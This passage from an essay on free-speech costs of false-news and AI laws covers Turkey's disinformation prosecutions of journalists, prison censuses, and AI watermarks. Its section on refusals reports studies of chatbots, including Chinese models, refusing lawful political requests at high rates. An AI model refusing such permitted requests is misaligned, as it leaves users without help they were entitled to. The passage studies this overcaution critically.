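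Legal scholars have tried to predict chilling effects from the text of the laws. In *Chilling Effect and Fake News Laws*, Sherstoboeva and Pavlenko (2026) graded the likely chilling effect of false-news rules in seven Asian jurisdictions. They looked mainly at how clear and how broad each law was, but also at whether it required knowledge, intent and harm, and who had the burden of proof. They graded the effect high in Singapore and China and moderate in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea, and they mainly blame vague drafting. However, the grades reflect the content of the laws rather than how people behave. Hong Kong's false-news rules received only a moderate grade, although residents had been deleting their old tweets after a different law came in.

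### Turkey's disinformation offence

Turkey has one of the best-documented false-information offences, and its wording is fairly narrow. Article 217/A of the penal code, in force since October 2022, covers only false information about security, public order or public health. The person must spread it publicly, in a way likely to disturb the peace, and "purely with the intent of creating anxiety, fear, or panic" (Söylemez's translation in *Disinformation law*). Singapore's false-message offence requires much less. A senior lawmaker from a party allied with the Turkish government repeatedly assured parliament that prosecutors would not use article 217/A against journalists. Turkey's Constitutional Court upheld the article in 2023.

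| What the records count | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations of anyone | October 2022 to October 2024 | 4,590 |
| People jailed | October 2022 to October 2024 | 33 |
| Journalists accused | October 2022 to early 2026 | 83 |
| Investigations of journalists | October 2022 to early 2026 | 54, of which prosecutors dropped 41 |
| Lawsuits against journalists | October 2022 to early 2026 | 39 |
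| Journalists sentenced to prison | October 2022 to early 2026 | 3, one of whom a court later acquitted |
| Journalists arrested or detained | January to 12 October 2026 | At least 22 |

A lawmaker from the ruling party gave the first two figures to a parliamentary committee, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey launches thousands of investigations under ‘disinformation law,’ jails 33 people*. Exiled Turkish journalists founded the center, which is critical of the government. The totals are approximate, because the yearly numbers the center reports add up to only 4,188, and *Publicly Disseminating Misleading Information*, by MLSA, an association that provides journalists with lawyers, treats the 4,590 as people, not investigations.

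bianet's *Disinformation law used against 83 journalists since 2022* gives the figures on journalists up to early 2026, and Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey's crackdown on journalists nears 'crisis point,' CPJ says* (2026) gives the latest count. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press-freedom group based in New York, reports that in April 2026 a court sentenced two more journalists to one year and three months each for their televised comments about trade with Israel (CPJ, 2026). They did not go to prison at once because the verdicts were subject to appeal.

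Few journalists have served a sentence under the article, but many have spent time in custody or under restrictions while awaiting a decision. İsmail Arı, a reporter who covers corruption, had been accused five times by March 2026, and each time prosecutors dropped the case or a court acquitted him. That month the police detained him during a holiday visit and drove him about 450 kilometres to Ankara overnight. He spent 75 days in jail before a court released him, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey uses disinformation law to silence journalists, CPJ says* (2026), and police arrested him again in October. In Becker's terms, such detentions raise the expected punishment for an honest report even if the chance of conviction is close to zero.

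Other journalists had to report to a police station or stay in the country, and bianet lists one who had to read and summarise two books on the limits of press freedom. Courts have also used deferred sentences, which stay off a person's criminal record if they commit no new offence for five years. MLSA's *Censorship Law Cases* (2026) counts seven such sentences among the cases it followed. A writer with a deferred sentence has a strong reason to avoid risky subjects for those five years.

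Söylemez reports that the authorities often don't tell a journalist which statement they consider misleading, which makes it nearly impossible to defend the report or learn what to avoid. Some of the accusations would be odd under any reading of the article. A court jailed Ali Tarakçı in September for predicting that an unnamed minister would resign, which was neither true nor false when he wrote it. CPJ's *Journalist Mehmet Yetim arrested in Turkey for ‘spreading disinformation’* (2026) reports that Yetim, an editor, was jailed in April over a report on a school incident although he had corrected his mistake.

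President Erdoğan has defended the fight against disinformation and warned of "digital fascism". The law's stated aim is reasonable, since a false alarm after an earthquake can endanger people. But the cases that MLSA followed after the February 2023 earthquakes mostly concerned criticism of how the state distributed aid.

These accusations concerned articles, posts and broadcasts, and none depended on AI. Such material can be prosecuted under an offence that covers any kind of false information. Minnesota's offence covers only realistic fake recordings, so a law like it would be harder to use against a reporter whose article displeases a minister.

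### Journalists in prison

CPJ counts the journalists in prison for their work on 1 December each year. Its *2025 journalist jailings remain stubbornly high; harsh prison conditions pervasive* reports 330, of whom 61% faced what CPJ calls anti-state charges. False news is only one of these charges, which also include terrorism, according to CPJ's *Attacks on the Press in 2024* (2025). For 2020, CPJ gave a separate number for false news, 34 of the 274 journalists then in prison. All three journalists Venezuela held in December 2025 faced false-news accusations, two of them after reporting on rising crime.

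A census taken on a single day misses short detentions. Turkey arrested 17 journalists in 2025, but only two of them were among the eight it had in prison on 1 December. Countries that detain many reporters for a few weeks each therefore look better in the census than countries that hold a few for years, although the short detentions may frighten just as many people.

### The law or the government behind it

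Repressive governments might adopt harsher laws on false information, so the laws could be a symptom of repression as much as a cause of self-censorship. To check whether harsh laws and repression go together, Abbas and colleagues scored each country's laws by the powers they grant, with five points for imprisonment, three for fines, two for removal of content and one for correction. They compared the scores with ratings of political freedom from Freedom House, an American research organisation.

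Across 132 jurisdictions, the correlation between freedom and the strength of legal powers was −0.35, so differences in freedom account for about 12% of the variation in those powers. Less free countries tend to have somewhat harsher laws, but many free countries have harsh ones too. Abbas and colleagues call the link modest and draw no causal conclusion. The score for legal powers measures them only on paper, so a country that uses its law weekly can score the same as one that has never used it.

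It is hard to isolate the effect of one law on self-censorship in Turkey, because a reporter who drops a story may be responding to any of several government actions. Turkish prosecutors opened 1,166,583 investigations for insult in 2024, including 115,516 for insulting public officials, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *More than 100,000 people investigated for insulting public officials in Turkey*. In the first ten months of that year, they opened 1,668 under the disinformation article. In autumn 2026, the authorities seized two broadcasters critical of the government, Halk TV and Sözcü TV, as CPJ's *Turkey / Europe & Central Asia* records.

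If parliament repealed article 217/A, prosecutors could often use another charge. The journalist Furkan Karabay spent 201 days in prison in 2025 on other charges. But the article gives prosecutors a disinformation charge they can use against a dry report about public money, which an insult charge fits poorly.

Comparing people under a law with similar people elsewhere, as Wang and Mayer do, comes closer to isolating the law's effect. Researchers could also compare topics the law covers with topics it doesn't. No published study appears to have made either comparison for an offence aimed at AI fakes.

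The Turkish record is therefore a poor guide to how the same wording would work in a country with independent courts. But the legal process can be a problem in democracies too. Big Brother Watch's British figures work out at about five arrests for every conviction, mostly for offensive rather than false messages. A review of 32 fake news laws by CNTI (2024), a research centre on news and technology, found that their language did little to protect fact-based reporting.

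### Lawful requests that chatbots refuse

A filter can block lawful speech even when no one is arrested. To study this, researchers have to decide which refusals count as censorship, since chatbots also refuse requests such as how to make a bomb. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) defines censorship as refusal because a subject is politically sensitive. It covers only explicit refusals, so it misses answers that censor by leaving out an embarrassing event.

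*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested Chinese-developed models with lawful, nonviolent political requests. Some only expressed a position, and others asked for help mobilising people.

| Request | Refused when it had little potential for collective action | Refused when it had a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |
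| Average | 32.6% | 59.7% |

The models could do the task. Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote a detailed plan for a lawful petition when the request concerned a Canadian city. The study also rules out simple confusion between opinion and organising as the explanation.

China's filtering rules forbid incitement to subversion. Organising a rally in favour of the government is not incitement to subversion, yet the models refused more than half of the requests for help with such rallies, as the theory of collateral censorship would predict. Refusal rates this high also suggest that China's 5% limit on wrong refusals has little effect on political requests.

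As with Turkey, it is hard to separate the effects of the legal tool from those of the government. A democracy that imposed a filtering duty would forbid different topics, and its courts could review them. But Western companies have over-blocked even without such a duty. In 2024 The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, compared six chatbots' rules on misinformation and hate speech with the UN standard for restricting speech and found them too vague and too broad. The chatbots also refused 40% of 140 requests on controversial subjects. Those models are long out of date, and NewsGuard found in its tests that leading chatbots had stopped declining questions about the news by August 2025. Companies can therefore change their filters quickly, including to tighten them if a law gives them a reason.

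*Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that users stay free to ask a chatbot anything, but a rule may stop them from getting an answer. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive information as well as to impart it. The same paper notes that this right can also support regulation, since citizens have an interest in both themselves and their neighbours being well informed. On that reading, a rule against chatbots inventing facts could serve the right to receive information, even though it seems to limit that right.

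Evidence on platform laws is older and more extensive, but it applies to AI providers only by analogy. American copyright law protects a platform from liability if it removes material after a complaint. In 2016 Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a sample from more than 100 million such complaints. About 4% concerned material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work, and another 28% were of doubtful validity. A platform that removes whatever people complain about will therefore take down a lot of lawful material.

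The Future of Free Speech also studied comments that had disappeared from Facebook and YouTube pages in France, Germany and Sweden. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of them were lawful, depending on the sample. Platforms also delete comments under their own rules, so the law explains only some of the deletions.

An AI provider is less able than a platform to judge content because it sees a request, not a finished post with its caption and audience. It could therefore make mistakes more often. But wrongly refusing a request may do less damage than wrongly deleting a post, which loses its readers, because the refused user can still write the text without help or try another tool.

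### What marking costs honest writers

Watermarks don't block text, but many people objected when Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026, and some Claude users cancelled their subscriptions. Mike Masnick, who runs the American technology site Techdirt, thinks they were right to be upset but for the wrong reasons. In a post collected in the site's *Deepfakes stories*, he has no sympathy for people who want to cheat and little concern that the watermark will lead to worse word choices. He worries mainly that a watermark shows only whether AI was used, not how, and that people who dislike AI will use it to accuse writers who only had AI check their drafts. Masnick uses AI to review and edit his articles, not to write them.

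Part of this burden comes from Anthropic's choices rather than the law. The EU does not require a mark on text that a model has merely tidied or translated, as Masnick acknowledges, but Anthropic marks it anyway, worldwide. Telling such text apart from other output would be difficult, and a company risks nothing under the Act by marking too much, so the over-marking is still a predictable result of the duty.

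Masnick also argues that the EU wrote the rule for a threat that never really arrived, because people have called out most deepfakes. That is too dismissive of the women in South Korea whose acquaintances made sexual images of them. His argument is stronger for text, since watermarking an essay does not help those women.

No one knows yet how many false accusations watermarks will cause, because the detectors are new and few people can use Anthropic's. Classifiers, which guess whether text is AI-generated without a watermark to check, have a bad record. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers through seven classifiers, which wrongly flagged an average of 61% as AI-generated. The same classifiers made very few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren.

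A watermark detector should do much better, but even a small error rate adds up over many essays. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human writing and its errors are independent, an honest student who submits 20 essays has an 18% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. Even a perfect detector would flag an essay that an honest student wrote and had Claude translate, and a teacher might take that as proof of cheating.

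The identifiers that California and China require in AI-made pictures don't name anyone, but a provider that keeps records could probably match them to an account. Someone who uses AI to illustrate a leaflet against the government has good reason to worry about this loss of privacy. Penney's respondents reacted more strongly to surveillance than to a new statute, so traceable identifiers might silence people whom anonymous ones would not. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

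### Which costs are visible

A prosecution usually has a named defendant, a court and a chance to appeal. Sinan Aygül, the first journalist convicted under Turkey's article 217/A, won his case in the country's highest appeal court. Laws that let an official body decide what is true often allow a challenge too. Abbas and colleagues found an express right of review or appeal in 68 of 97 such instruments, compared with 96 of 240 instruments without that power, though they note that a right on paper does not guarantee an independent judge.

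When a chatbot refuses a request, the user usually gets a polite sentence and no way to appeal. The user can't tell whether a law, a company policy or a technical fault caused the refusal. Users also may not know when their text carries a hidden watermark.

But most of the effect of punishing users is probably hidden. Turkey's justice ministry has repeatedly refused to release statistics on article 217/A, and no ministry could count the reporters who dropped a story because of such a law. Chatbot refusals are easier to measure, because a researcher can send a chatbot thousands of paired requests and publish the results. Regulators could require providers to run such tests, as China's standard already does in a different form, and could let outsiders choose the questions.

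A harm's visibility is also separate from its severity. A refused request may take a minute of a user's time, while Arı lost 75 days. The harm from a filter comes from its scale, since one company's rule can affect millions of requests a day.

### People whom fakes silence

Supporters of both kinds of law can reply that fabricated content also suppresses speech. In 2018 someone put the face of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub into a pornographic video and spread it widely. Ayyub said afterwards that she had become much more cautious about what she posted. In a UNESCO survey published in 2021, 30% of the women journalists who answered said they had censored themselves on social media in response to online violence. The survey covered threats and abuse of every kind, so it can't show how much of this self-censorship was due to deepfakes, and the respondents were not a random sample.

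In Penney's survey, women's answers suggested that a law against cyberbullying might make them more willing to share things online. The question was hypothetical, but the result is a reason not to assume that every speech offence only reduces speech.

This argument supports laws that protect an identifiable victim, such as sexual deepfake offences and bans on nude-image tools. It gives little support to an offence that protects public confidence in a ministry, because lies about a ministry do not silence it. It also gives little support to marking duties. A clear AI label on the video would have shown viewers that it was fake, but Ayyub would still have had to live with their having seen it.
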